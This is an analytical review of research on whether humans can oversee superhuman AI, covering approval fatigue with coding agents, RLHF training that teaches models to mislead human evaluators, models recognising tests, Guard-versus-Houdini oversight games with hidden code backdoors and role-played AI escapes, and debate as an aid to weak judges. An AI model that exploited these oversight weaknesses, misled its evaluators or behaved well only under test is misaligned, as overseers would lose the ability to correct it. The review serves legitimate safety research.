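Whether overseers get bored depends on how often the system errs, which is different from how much better it is than they are. A bank's payment software may almost never make a mistake, and the person watching it will get bored even though the software is narrow. A superhuman AI working on problems beyond any human expert might be wrong quite often and still outperform everyone. In that case, its overseers would have other difficulties, but not the boredom that comes from rare errors.

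Many remedies for the low-prevalence effect have failed. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists several, including showing people which parts of an image they have not looked at and making them wait before they answer. The researchers had more success when they mixed 50 images with known targets into 250 ordinary ones and showed participants where each known target had been. Many countries require airports to do something similar by projecting fake weapons into X-ray images of real bags. For breast screening, though, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting known cases did not improve detection over having two people read each image.

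Planted targets also helped mainly with real targets that resembled them. An organisation overseeing a superhuman AI could plant the kinds of error it already knows about, which might keep its staff alert to those. It could not plant kinds of error that nobody there would recognise.

### Having nothing to check against

A computer may decide faster than a person, take more into account and apply more precise criteria. Bainbridge wrote that the human monitor of such a computer "has been given an impossible task." The monitor cannot check the computer's decisions as it makes them, and can only judge whether they seem acceptable. But if the computer was installed because human judgment was not good enough, the monitor's sense of what is acceptable is a poor test.

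The task becomes possible again if the overseer knows something the system does not. The few bail judges who beat the algorithm seem to have done it this way, partly because the algorithm considered only certain facts about each defendant. A superhuman AI could read the whole case file and ask its own questions, so a judge would have much less to add than when overseeing a narrow algorithm.

Overseers of a superhuman AI would still know what they want. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an automated check on the commands of Claude Code, the company's coding agent. In a test on 52 real actions in which the agent had gone further than its user wanted, the check missed 17%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. A user who tells the agent to "clean up" some proposed changes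 knows whether she meant it to overwrite the project's history.

Figures on real use fit this explanation. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users reject 39% of the plans the agent submits for approval, but only 3% of its requests for permission to take a particular action. A user can compare a plan with her own intentions, whereas judging an action may require technical knowledge. But users may also reject plans as a convenient way to revise them, so the difference doesn't prove that they oversee plans better.

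An overseer also loses independence if she relies on the system's own account of its work. Anthropic hides the agent's explanations from the automated check so that the agent cannot use them to steer it towards a bad decision. People who use an agent often have little besides its explanations to rely on, because the full record of its actions is too long to read.

### Too many requests

An overseer with more outputs to check has less time for each. Anthropic uses the term "approval fatigue" for when a coding agent keeps asking for permission and its users stop paying close attention to what they approve. The company first reported that users accepted 93% of these requests, and later put the figure at 97%. Like the Spanish police's 95%, these figures alone are weak evidence of poor oversight, because most of the requests were probably harmless.

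Anthropic ran an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers. Partway through each tester's session, it replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The company's automated check blocked 89% of the same commands, and its rate did not fall in longer sessions.

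The testers worked in a test environment, so they had less to lose than people working on their own projects. Anthropic also had a product to promote, since it was replacing permission requests with the automated check. But it found a similar difference in real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. The programmer Simon Willison accepts that this kind of fatigue is real but points out that the check still let through 11% of the dangerous commands in the experiment.

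This decline looks like fatigue or habit, which a different way of working might prevent. A capability gap does not explain it, because the commands were clearly dangerous and the testers presumably knew as much about programming after 50 requests as at the start.

New users let Claude Code act without asking in about 20% of sessions, and users with roughly 750 sessions of experience do so in more than 40%, according to The Decoder's report on Anthropic's data. But experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of its steps compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this to mean that beginners check each step in advance, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. That may be a better use of their attention, but the figures don't measure whether they step in at the right moments.

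The number of outputs a person must check depends on how an organisation sets up the work. A superhuman AI could produce far more than people could read, but its owners would decide which of its actions needed approval and how many people to employ as reviewers. They could also slow it down. Bainbridge noted that a computer whose decisions people must follow in detail has to work at a speed and by methods they can follow, even if these are less efficient. Some kinds of correction are also infrequent. A company decides whether to retrain a model far less often than a user decides whether to run a command, and it can spend weeks deciding.

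### Losing the skill to judge

Bainbridge worried that people monitoring automated plants in her day relied on skills they had gained by running plants by hand, and that later generations would lack those skills. Evidence of skill loss has begun to appear in medicine. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which clinicians' ability to detect tumours without AI had dropped by 6% three months after they began using AI support. They caution that research on how AI affects people's skills is at an early stage.

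Mitchell and colleagues argue that people who oversee AI agents become worse at it by doing it. When an agent does the work, its user has fewer occasions to gather evidence or weigh alternatives herself. She gradually comes to just approve the agent's work, and loses track of the state of the project. When the agent goes wrong, she needs the abilities she has stopped practising. People who use agents from the beginning of their careers may never acquire those abilities.

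They also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers commonly train AI systems on people's reactions to their output, and a tired user is more likely to approve a confident summary that is easy to skim. If training rewards her approval, the agent will learn to produce more such summaries, and users will scrutinise its work even less. This can happen without developers intending it. Risk scores generally lack this loop because developers train them on outcomes such as new arrests, not on judges' approval of the scores.

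The loop is a prediction, and much of the evidence that using agents wears down people's skills comes from self-reports and early studies. Anthropic's experiment doesn't settle the matter, because a decline within one session could be temporary tiredness. Mitchell and colleagues argue against the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They say that a search engine returns pages for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that she has to authorise as it works, and that agents are changing too fast for people to adapt.

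People lose skills they stop using, whether the system doing the work is narrow or general, and whether or not it is better than they are. However, a narrow system takes over one kind of work and leaves people practising the rest, while a general one could take over most of what they do. But if an AI far outperforms the best doctors, a doctor who has lost a little of her skill is hardly worse at checking its diagnoses. The loss matters more if the hospital switches the AI off, because doctors then have to find the tumours without it.

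### Weak authority and weak incentives

An overseer may notice an error and still let it pass. Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight can make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do so, which creates an illusion of human control. Even an overseer with enough authority may not object if doing so is too burdensome. In the experiment with 2,784 people, participants were less likely to correct the AI's mistakes when doing so took extra effort.

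Users of coding agents want the work done, which gives them a strong reason not to look too closely. Anthropic reports that among its business customers, people who used the automated check completed about 25% more code changes than those who did not. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that nobody who benefits from approving an AI's work should review it, and that employers should drop productivity targets that discourage scrutiny. Rewards can make some difference to how well people search. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, people found rare targets faster and more accurately when rewards were unequal, though how often a target appeared had a stronger effect than the reward.

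Incentives can also make people override too much. Bainbridge knew of a plant where managers had to be present during the night shift, or the operators would switch the process to manual. She linked this to the importance of skill to workers, who find watching a machine boring and lose status by doing it.

A regulator's legal power over an AI doesn't depend on what the AI can do. A legislature could give a regulator full authority to shut down a superhuman AI, or it could give the regulator a title and no power. But people would lose more by stopping a more valuable AI, so the regulator would probably come under greater pressure to leave it alone.

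### What better design could remove

According to Bengio and colleagues, the strength and persistence of automation bias seem to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for their decisions. Better design should therefore reduce some of it. They suggest helping people form accurate expectations of a system's performance and making them think slowly before they accept its answer. Organisations could also hold people more accountable, or run drills to test whether staff rely on AI too much. Researchers developed some of these measures for older kinds of automation, and how well the measures work depends heavily on the setting. Users may also dislike them, because people often use AI to avoid the effort these measures require.

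How much design can help depends on why the oversight failed. For example, Mitchell and colleagues suggest that people record their own view before they see the AI's recommendation. This would help a radiologist who could have read the mammogram correctly but adopted the suggested category. It would do much less for the overseer who is right in only 2% of her disagreements with the system, because she still could not tell when to prefer her own answer.

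| Cause | What it depends on | With superhuman AI | What design could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deference to a system believed to be better | The belief, which a capability gap makes true | Gets worse | Reduce unwarranted deference only |
| Lapses of attention when errors are rare | A low error rate | Persists where the AI rarely errs | Help with known kinds of error |
| No independent information | The capability gap; narrowness makes it milder | Gets worse, except about the overseer's own wishes | Little |
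| Too many cases, too little time | Neither narrowness nor the gap | Persists if people must approve many outputs | Remove much of it |
| Loss of skill through disuse | Neither, though general systems affect more skills | Persists and spreads to more kinds of work | Slow it with regular practice |
| Weak authority or incentives | Neither | Persists unless institutions change | Remove much of it |

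None of the six causes requires the system to be narrow, so moving to superhuman AI does not automatically remove any of them. But the second premise is too broad if it means that all six must persist. For example, a company could ask a rested, well-paid team with real authority to decide once a month whether to keep running its AI. Testers' failure to stop an obviously dangerous command after 50 requests would be weak evidence about how that team would do. The mammography experiments, in which access to the evidence was not enough, would be more relevant.

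## How a capability gap changes detection

A rested, well-paid team that meets once a month still has to recognise the AI's mistakes. The radiologists in the mammography experiments often failed to do this, even though they could have diagnosed the images without help. A team overseeing a superhuman AI would often judge work that none of its members could do. According to the second premise, that should make errors harder to detect.

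### Work the overseer cannot redo

The surest way to check a calculation is to redo it. Someone who can't redo it has to look for signs of good work, such as clear reasoning, or wait for the results. Yudkowsky argues that people overseeing a far more capable AI would usually be in this position, because the AI would consider options they had never thought of and the effects of its plans would depend on facts they did not know. He compares them to thirteenth-century people who see a correct design for an air conditioner and still can't tell why cold air comes out. In his view, if people can work out everything a plan will do before the AI carries it out, the AI is weaker than they are in that area.

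The comparison supports a narrower claim, that trying out a plan can show that it achieves its purpose without revealing its side effects. Someone in the thirteenth century could have tested whether the machine worked by switching it on and feeling the cold air. But he could not have looked for effects he had no idea of, such as the damage some refrigerants do to the ozone layer. Trying out a plan is also a poor method if the first failure would be a disaster.

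Detection also depends on the kind of gap. Christiano (2022), in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, replies to Yudkowsky that AI systems may understand little that people don't. Their advantage might come from thinking much faster, while they understand much the same things only slightly better than people do, or even less well. Overseers could then follow the AI's reasoning if they had enough time.

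### Too fast to follow

People overseeing a superhuman AI may not have time to detect its failures. In *Control Inversion*, Aguirre (2025) argues that people could not meaningfully control a superintelligence, an AI far beyond human ability, even if its goals matched theirs perfectly. He says control requires people to understand the system and be able to change its goals, limit its behaviour, override its decisions and shut it down. He compares human overseers to a chief executive who experiences time at one-fiftieth of the speed of her company. Jack Clark of Anthropic writes in his newsletter, *Import AI 435* (2025), that several working weeks would pass while she slept, and her well-meaning staff would find ways to work without her.

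At that ratio, an eight-hour night lasts 400 hours for the company, or ten 40-hour weeks. By the time she notices a bad decision, the company may have built months of work on it, even though nobody is hiding anything from her. She still has the authority to reverse the decision, but doing so is now far more disruptive.

People can make a machine wait for them, as Bainbridge noted of industrial computers. Aguirre expects competition to prevent this, because developers who let their AI act alone will outpace those who don't. This is a claim about incentives, so the capability gap alone doesn't make the executive's difficulty unavoidable. Her story is also a thought experiment, so it can't be used to measure how much a given difference in speed would reduce oversight.

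An overseer who cannot read everything can still read a random sample. Suppose an AI produces 10,000 outputs, 1% of them contain the same kind of error, and she checks 200 at random. She has about an 87% chance of seeing at least one of the errors. If she recognises only 40% of the errors she sees, she still has about a 55% chance of catching at least one. But a single disastrous output among the 10,000 has only a 2% chance of being in her sample. Sampling is therefore much better at finding repeated errors than one-off errors, and a company deciding whether to retrain its AI is mostly looking for repeated ones.

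### Learning what passes inspection

Sampling helps only if people can recognise the errors. Developers commonly train language models with *reinforcement learning from human feedback*. People rate a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and developers then train the first model to produce outputs with high predicted ratings. If the raters make predictable mistakes, the first model can score well by exploiting them.

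In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether this happens without anyone intending it. They trained one small language model to answer questions about long passages and argue for its answers, and another to write programs. They rewarded the answering model based on predicted human ratings. They rewarded the programming model for passing the two simplest tests for each problem, because a pilot study had shown that human evaluators mostly rely on a few simple tests of their own.

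The researchers then had people judge outputs from before and after the training without telling them which was which. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes for each answer and could consult the passage. Ten students who knew the programming language had ten minutes for each program and could run it. The training barely changed how often the models were right, but people approved their outputs more often afterward. The table shows how often the evaluators caught the error on problems that the model got wrong both before and after training.

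| Task and source of the reward | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Answering questions, ratings of similar arguments | 59.0% | 34.9% |
| Answering questions, chatbot users' general preferences | 53.3% | 29.8% |
| Programming, the two simplest tests | 70.4% | 52.1% |

With the first kind of reward, evaluators misjudged 58.5% of all the answers they saw after training, which is worse than tossing a coin. They put in at least as much effort as they had before training. Readers still used their full three minutes, and programmers spent slightly longer on the later programs and wrote slightly more tests.

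The evaluators' comments help explain the change. Before training, the answering model often argued for wrong answers inconsistently, sometimes starting with one option and ending by defending the other. Afterwards it stuck to its answer, and the evidence it invented was more convincing. Before training, wrong programs usually failed the first test an evaluator wrote. After training, some passed every test the evaluator wrote, and the code was harder to read, so evaluators relied even more on those tests.

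Wen and colleagues' experiment therefore gives some support to Mitchell and colleagues' feedback loop, in which training on approval produces work that people scrutinise less well. But it isn't evidence about a capability gap, because the models had not become better at their tasks. The evaluators did worse because of what the training rewarded. When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, the models became more accurate, and their remaining errors misled people far less often.

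That remedy requires a way to know which outputs are correct. For the passages, the researchers had the consensus of several people who had read them without a time limit, and for the programs they had an average of 34 tests per problem. Developers of a superhuman AI might have nothing comparable for its most advanced work, so a capability gap would indirectly make the problem worse by making them more likely to rely on approval instead.

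The models were small even for 2024, and the evaluators had only minutes, so the size of the effect may not carry over to current systems or to slower review. Wen and colleagues also tried to detect the incorrect programs by examining the model's internal activity. Their method had worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did little better than chance on the model that had become misleading by accident.

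### Recognising a test

A risk-scoring algorithm gives a defendant the same score in an audit as in court, so an auditor can learn from tests how it behaves in use. But a system that can tell when it is being tested may behave differently at other times. Bengio and colleagues report that it has become more common for AI models to distinguish between test settings and real use.

Suppose a model would do something harmful in 5% of situations of a certain kind, and an overseer tests it in 100 of them. She should see about five failures, and the chance that she sees none is below 1%. Now suppose the model recognises 80 of the tests and always behaves well in those. She should see about one failure, and the chance that she sees none rises to about 36%. If she sees none, she might reasonably conclude the model is safe, although it is as dangerous as before.

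A model that recognises a test may still act as it would have anyway, so recognising tests does not show that a model is deceiving anyone. Overseers can make tests more realistic or study records of real use, but a more capable model would presumably be better at noticing small signs that a test is artificial. Narrow algorithms hardly pose this problem, so the record of human oversight does not reflect it. In this respect, studies of risk scores and mammograms would make overseeing superhuman AI look easier than it is.

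### Putting numbers on the gap

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure how oversight changes as the gap grows. They had language models play games in which one side, the Guard, tries to catch or stop the other, the Houdini. Each model received one rating as a Guard and another as a Houdini, on the Elo scale that chess players use. If the Guard's rating is E_G and the Houdini's is E_H, the Guard's chance of winning is

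p = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400)).

The Guard wins 50% of the time when the two ratings are equal, 24% when the Houdini is 200 points ahead, 9% when it is 400 points ahead, and 1% when it is 800 points ahead.

These ratings measure skill at one game. For general capability, the researchers used ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two models and vote for the better one. They estimated how much extra general capability improves play in each game. They expected it to make no difference below some minimum, then to help steadily, and to stop helping once a player has mastered the game. For example, extra intelligence doesn't help against a perfect player of noughts and crosses. Likewise, if there is a limit to how well a kind of error can be hidden, greater capability would eventually stop making it harder to find.

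#### Oversight in steps

A weak overseer might also do better with intermediate steps. In *nested* oversight, a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then becomes trusted and checks a still stronger one. Every step has to succeed, so the chance of overall success is the product of the chances at each step.

For example, assume that each point of general capability is worth one point in the game, and that a Guard has a 200-point advantage over an equally capable Houdini. A Houdini with 500 more points of general capability than the Guard is then 300 points ahead in the game, and the Guard wins 15% of the time. With one intermediate model halfway between them, the Houdini's lead at each step is only 50 points. The Guard wins each step 43% of the time and both steps 18% of the time. With three steps, the Guard wins each step 55% of the time but all three only 16% of the time.

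The intermediate model helps because Guards have an advantage over equally capable opponents. Engels and colleagues show that without this advantage, a single step would be best, because each extra step would add more risk than it removed. They also point out that risk accumulates over repeated checks if one failure means permanent loss of control. With a 1% chance of failure per check, the chance of keeping control falls to half after about 69 checks.

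#### Why the games differ

The last column of the table gives the estimated chance of success when the system is 400 points ahead in *general* capability and the overseers use the best number of steps.

| Game | The Guard's task | More capable Guards | More capable Houdinis | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Choose between two answers after two AIs have argued | Do better | Do about the same | 51.7% |
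| Mafia | As five villagers, find the killer among them | Do better | Do better, but gain less | 13.5% |
| Backdoored code | Spot a fault that someone hid in a program | Hardly improve | Do much better | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a role-played story | Do better | Do about the same | 9.4% |

Debate's 51.7% looks far better than the results for the other games mainly because the judge has only two answers to choose from. Guessing would be right half the time, so 51.7% is barely better than chance. In the other games, random play almost never wins.

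Capability affects the two sides in wargames much as it does in debate, but the Guard usually loses. A Houdini gained little from being more capable, so a Guard that lost to a much stronger Houdini would probably have lost to an equal one too. The Guard's low win rate therefore has less to do with the capability gap than with a scenario that makes escape easy.

In the backdoored code game, more capable Houdinis won more often because more of their hidden faults worked. A fault counted only if the program still passed its normal tests but produced a wrong result on an input the Houdini chose, and weaker models often could not write one in five attempts. Among the faults that worked, those written by more capable models were no harder for Guards to spot. The game is evidence that a capability gap makes a system more dangerous, but not that it makes the system's errors harder to recognise.

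#### From games to oversight

The models' general ratings ran from 1103 to 1377, a spread of 274 points. The results for a gap of 400 therefore extrapolate the fitted trends beyond the observed data, and they assume that neither side reaches a level where more capability stops helping. The models date from early 2025 or before, and none was superhuman in the relevant sense.

The games are simple too. The researchers told the Houdinis to deceive, and a system with its own reasons to deceive may behave differently. Many of the hidden faults would have been obvious to a person reading the code, but no people acted as Guards. The general ratings come from the same kind of user votes that Wen and colleagues used in one of their experiments, where training on those votes made wrong answers more convincing. A model's general rating may therefore partly measure how persuasive it is.

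The percentages are therefore poor forecasts of what would happen with superhuman AI. The differences between games are more useful because they suggest that the effect of a capability gap depends on the task. Engels and colleagues recommend choosing forms of oversight in which the overseer starts with an advantage and benefits from becoming more capable, while the other side benefits little from doing the same.

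### Whether checking is easier than producing

Many tasks are easier to check than to do. Christiano says that in research and development, "verification is much, much easier than generation in virtually every domain". He thinks Yudkowsky is probably wrong, and certainly overconfident, to claim that people could not check an AI's contributions to AI safety research. *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law* gives everyday examples. A sudoku takes a long time to solve, but anyone can check a completed grid. Engineers may need years to write the code behind a website like Instagram, but a visitor can quickly see whether the site works.

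A sudoku has a few fixed rules, and everything needed to check a solution against them is on the page. A visitor to a website sees much less of what she would need to check that it works properly. She can tell that her photos load, but not whether the site is leaking her messages.

John Wentworth, another AI safety researcher, thinks that most things people want resemble the website. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), he expects that if he researched something in his house in depth, such as his keyboard or refrigerator, he would usually find it worse than it should be in some way he had never noticed. Buyers who don't notice a flaw don't pay to avoid it, so manufacturers have little reason to fix it. He expects the same problem when people delegate safety research to AI, because they don't fully understand what they want or which features of the work to examine.

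One reader of Wentworth's post replied that looking into popular products had mostly taught them about clever features, and that a purchase can be worthwhile even if a better product was possible. This is a fair objection to Wentworth's general pessimism about delegation, since a safety measure with a hidden flaw may still reduce risk, just as a refrigerator with a hidden flaw still keeps food cold. But it doesn't help an overseer who has to find the flaw. Another commenter distinguished between work that confuses a reviewer, who can send it back, and work that a reviewer confidently approves after overlooking something. Only the second kind passes review, and the training that Wen and colleagues studied produced more of it.

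Even if Christiano is right that checking work is easier than producing it, an overseer may still be unable to check the work of a much more capable system. If checking a piece of work takes a tenth of the effort of producing it, she could keep up with a system that produces ten times as much as she could, but not with one that produces fifty times as much. Some work may also be too far beyond her to check, even though checking it would be easier than producing it.

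### Proofs and research proposals

Mathematicians can write a proof in a formal language so precise that a simple program can confirm that each step follows from the ones before, which isn't possible for most other work. The program doesn't need to be able to understand the proof or find it, so a capability gap doesn't affect this part of the check.

Overseers can sometimes check an AI's work even when they could not have produced it. Suppose an AI wrote a formal proof of a theorem that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. If a proof-checking program accepted the proof, people could be confident that the theorem followed from its assumptions.

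But the program would check only whether the conclusion followed, so people would still have to decide whether the formal statement meant what they intended. Aguirre allows that a similar approach might in theory make superintelligence controllable, if developers extended its abilities slowly and formally verified the system as they went. He thinks this would require a near-complete reversal of how developers work now.

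It would also require a precise statement of what the system should do. Wentworth observes that writing such a statement for ordinary software can take as much work as writing the program. Nobody has one for a question like "Is this AI safe to keep running?" *Can we safely automate alignment research?* therefore argues that some kinds of AI safety research are much easier to evaluate than others.

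Choosing which research to pursue is probably one of the harder kinds of work to check, because no program can verify the choice. Suppose researchers asked an AI to pick the better proposal in each of 100 pairs of safety proposals, and scored it by how often it agreed with a panel of experts. If the experts were right about 80 pairs, an AI that was right about all 100 would score 80%. An AI that repeated the experts' 20 mistakes and made 20 more of its own would also score 80%, although it would be right about only 60 pairs.

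A score based on expert opinion could not distinguish a superhuman judge of proposals from a much poorer one, whereas a proof checker would accept a correct proof from either. If the judge and the experts disagreed about which of two proposals was better, someone would have to carry out both to find out who was right, and might still disagree with the experts about which had worked.

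## Whether AI assistants make overseers competent

Help from other AI systems might make up for the causes of failure, contrary to the argument's third premise that nothing new in the superhuman case does. The judge near Seville had a risk score but nothing to help her check it. Someone overseeing a superhuman AI could have hundreds of AI assistants that read its work as fast as it appeared, without tiring. The AI Guards in Engels and colleagues' games did a similar job, but no human had to act on what they found. Whether assistants can make up for a capability gap depends on how much they improve people's judgments.

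### Critique, debate and consultancy

In *critique*, one AI gives an answer and another looks for faults in it. In *debate*, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a judge chooses between them. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018, hoping that lying convincingly would be harder than refuting a lie. Researchers often compare debate with *consultancy*, in which a single AI argues for one answer, right or wrong, and the judge may question it.

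Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, asked people about American policy on supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s. One answer was that the United States banned such flights, which held back an existing market. The other was that it paid for exploratory research and then gave up because the idea was not viable. The first is correct, but a judge who has never heard of Concorde might not know that a market existed.

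A consultant arguing for the wrong answer could truthfully tell the judge that Congress paid for the development of an American supersonic airliner and cancelled it in 1971. She could ask questions, but she wouldn't know to ask about a ban. In a debate, a second AI could reply that the government banned civilian supersonic flights in 1973 and that Concorde was carrying passengers by 1976. The first might answer, correctly, that the ban covered only flights over land, but this would concede that there was a ban. The judge could then choose the right answer without knowing anything about aviation. In critique, the second AI would point out that the first had left out the ban, without having to defend a rival answer.

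*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) explains that consultancy is hard to judge because, when a consultant presents no contrary evidence, the judge can't tell whether none exists or the consultant is hiding it. Recchia and colleagues note that judges in the same experiments agreed more often with stronger consultants and became less accurate as a result. An overseer who relies on a superhuman AI's own account of its work is in much the same position.

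### How much judges gain from a debate

Carro and colleagues studied 507 people in five conditions. Participants answered questions about ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about. They chose an answer, either read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 or questioned a consultant, and then chose again. The researchers also had weaker AI models judge the debates.

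| Judge and method | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| People, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| People, consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| GPT-5.2, debate | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| Gemma-3-4B, debate | 72.3% | 47.5% |

The first row covers only about 90 people, who began below the 50% expected from guessing, so some of their improvement may have been luck. Nor is 57.6% clearly better than guessing in a group of that size. But other participants read the same kind of debate before discussing it in groups, and 61% of the two sets combined, roughly 200 people, chose correctly, which is hard to attribute to chance. Debate probably helped, though about four in ten still chose the wrong answer.

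Participants' confidence was a useful guide to which judgments to trust. Of those who were at least 85% confident after the debate, 75% were right, but they made up only 28% of the total. When Carro and colleagues combined individual judgments into group votes and gave more weight to confident people, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Group discussion after the debate barely helped.

Most of the AI judges gained little or no accuracy from the debates, and some became less accurate. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks. The AI judges had probably learned many of the relevant facts in training, which left less for a debate to add. Their results still matter for plans to have weaker AI systems oversee stronger ones, because they show that debate can make an initially accurate judge less accurate.

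These questions were also simpler than most of what an overseer of superhuman AI would face. Each had two possible answers and was hard because it required an unfamiliar fact. A debater can state such a fact in a sentence. It is less clear that debate could show an overseer the faults in a long plan when those faults depend on how hundreds of steps fit together.

### When an assistant offers something to check

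*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) studied harder tasks and found a pattern in when help works. A strong model solved programming problems or abstract visual puzzles and argued for its solution. In the debates, a second copy of it acted as critic and could agree or disagree. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. The researchers scored judges separately on correct and incorrect solutions and averaged the two scores, so a judge could not score well by approving everything.

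The last two columns show how often a judge that reached the correct verdict had worked through the problem for itself.

| Strong model and judge | Gain from debate over consultancy, in points | Judge checked, consultancy | Judge checked, debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | 14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
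| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | 1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

Debate helped in the first three pairings, where the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge treated the critic's statements as claims to verify. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge often just summarised what the critic had said. The gain in the first pairing fell to 7.3 points when the researchers gave the judge simpler instructions.

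Where debate helped, the judges' hit rate rose by 7 to 10 percentage points while their false-alarm rate hardly changed, so they had become better at recognising errors, not merely more suspicious. Nearly all of the gain came from the critic's first message, and further rounds of argument made no measurable difference. A busy overseer might therefore need to read only one objection.

Both conditions held in three pairings and neither held in the other two, so the results can't show whether either condition alone would be enough. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal later described the pattern, in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, as a minimum level of capability that the judge must reach. All the judges were AI models too, and the tasks had answers that a computer could check.

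If people resemble these judges, a wider capability gap would affect the two conditions in opposite ways. A superhuman critic should easily be better than a person at spotting faulty work, provided it reports what it finds. But the person would find it harder to check the critic's claims. She can test a claim that a program fails when a user enters zero, but she may have to take the critic's word that an economic plan will fail because of an interaction among forty variables.

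Judges can choose the wrong answer even after hearing a correct criticism of it. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) reports a review of 12 debates about logic puzzles in which an AI judge chose the wrong answer. Eleven of these failures came from the judge's own logical errors, and the losing debater often identified the flaw in its opponent's argument.

#### Debt collectors' court filings

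*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) shows what checkable help can do with real documents from American debt cases. When someone doesn't respond to a lawsuit, the court can give the other side a *default judgment*, in effect a win without a contest. Court staff in Los Angeles have about four minutes to confirm that a debt collector has met more than a dozen legal requirements. The study examined 188 cases in which the court had granted a default judgment. It found defects in 4% that should have prevented the judgment, and inconsistencies in another 10% that should have reduced the amount.

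They then had 66 law students review files from these cases, which averaged about 55 pages. Students did half of the evaluations with an AI assistant that marked whether each requirement was met, quoted the relevant passage, and linked to its page. With the assistant, students were 5.3 percentage points more accurate on the average requirement, a relative gain of 6.0%, and took 26% less time.

The improvement was much larger for one kind of error, in which the collector asked for more than its original complaint allowed. This error appeared in 18 of the 204 evaluations in each group. Unaided students caught 61% of these errors with a false-alarm rate of 7%, and students with the assistant caught 94% with a false-alarm rate of 9%. Their ability to tell errors from sound requests, measured by d′, was about 1.8 without the assistant and 2.9 with it, though 18 cases are too few for a precise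 estimate.

In this study, the AI helped students review debt collectors' work, so the study is closer to assisted oversight than the mammography experiments, in which people were checking the AI's own suggestions. The assistant alone was almost as accurate as students using it. Averaged over the seven requirements, unaided students were right about 88% of the time, the assistant alone about 93%, and students with the assistant about 94%. The students accepted some of the assistant's mistakes but caught most of them.

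The collectors' errors were mostly hard to find but easy to recognise. Once a student had the two sums, she could see that they did not match. The assistant saved her the search, and its quotations let her confirm what it said. Quotations would also help people catch a superhuman AI's false statements about a document, but they would help much less if the AI quoted only true facts and drew the wrong conclusion from them.

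### Research that confirms the AI's answer

Recchia and colleagues tested simpler kinds of assistance and found no overall gain. In their first experiment, 192 people each answered four difficult questions about law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. They could consult a chatbot whose initial answer was right for three of the four. Their accuracy rose from 55% to 71% after they talked to it, but accepting all its initial answers would have given them 75%.

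When the chatbot's initial answer was wrong, people ended up right in 72 of 192 cases (about 38%). In 20 of those 72, the chatbot had switched to the right answer during the conversation. In another 40, people noticed contradictions in its responses or worked out the answer from the information it provided. Half of the participants had first read the chatbot's arguments for both answers, as in a very short debate, and they did better than the rest when its initial answer was wrong. But a more capable system would probably contradict itself less, which would remove one of the main clues these people used.

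In the second experiment, 106 freelancers had more time and could search the whole internet. Each answered 48 questions over several weeks. For each question, they saw an AI's answer, which was right 75% of the time, and then did about 20 minutes of research. Half of them also received a list of questions from the same AI to guide their research. Freelancers with the list were right 73% of the time, and those without it were right 74% of the time.

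After doing research, both groups were more confident in the AI's answer, even when it was wrong. Their confidence rose less for wrong answers than for right ones, so the research had some value, but for wrong answers it should have lowered their confidence. Recchia and colleagues think people took evidence for any of the AI's claims as support for its conclusion. A wrong answer can contain many true statements, so someone who looks up a few of them may be reassured.

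Ten other people researched the questions without seeing an AI's answer, and averaged 73%. Two of them got nearly 90% right, better than anyone in the main experiment, and two did little better than guessing. Nearly all of those who saw the AI's answer scored between these extremes, most of them close to the AI's own score of 75%. The AI's answer may have helped the weakest researchers and held back the strongest, but ten people are too few to establish this.

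Paying for accuracy did not prevent false confidence. The last 39 freelancers to join received an extra $15 for every correct answer but, like earlier participants, became more confident in wrong answers. Those who had the AI's list of questions were right 75% of the time and those without it 74%, compared with 72% and 74% among earlier participants. Recchia and colleagues didn't assign people to the bonus at random, and they changed some of the instructions at the same time, so this comparison can't isolate the bonus's effect.

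These results seem to conflict with a 2022 experiment in which people talking to a language model did better than either the people or the model alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that, on the factual questions, people who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to answer correctly than those who exchanged one or none. Much of the benefit could therefore have come from people answering the questions they already knew and accepting the model's answers to the rest.

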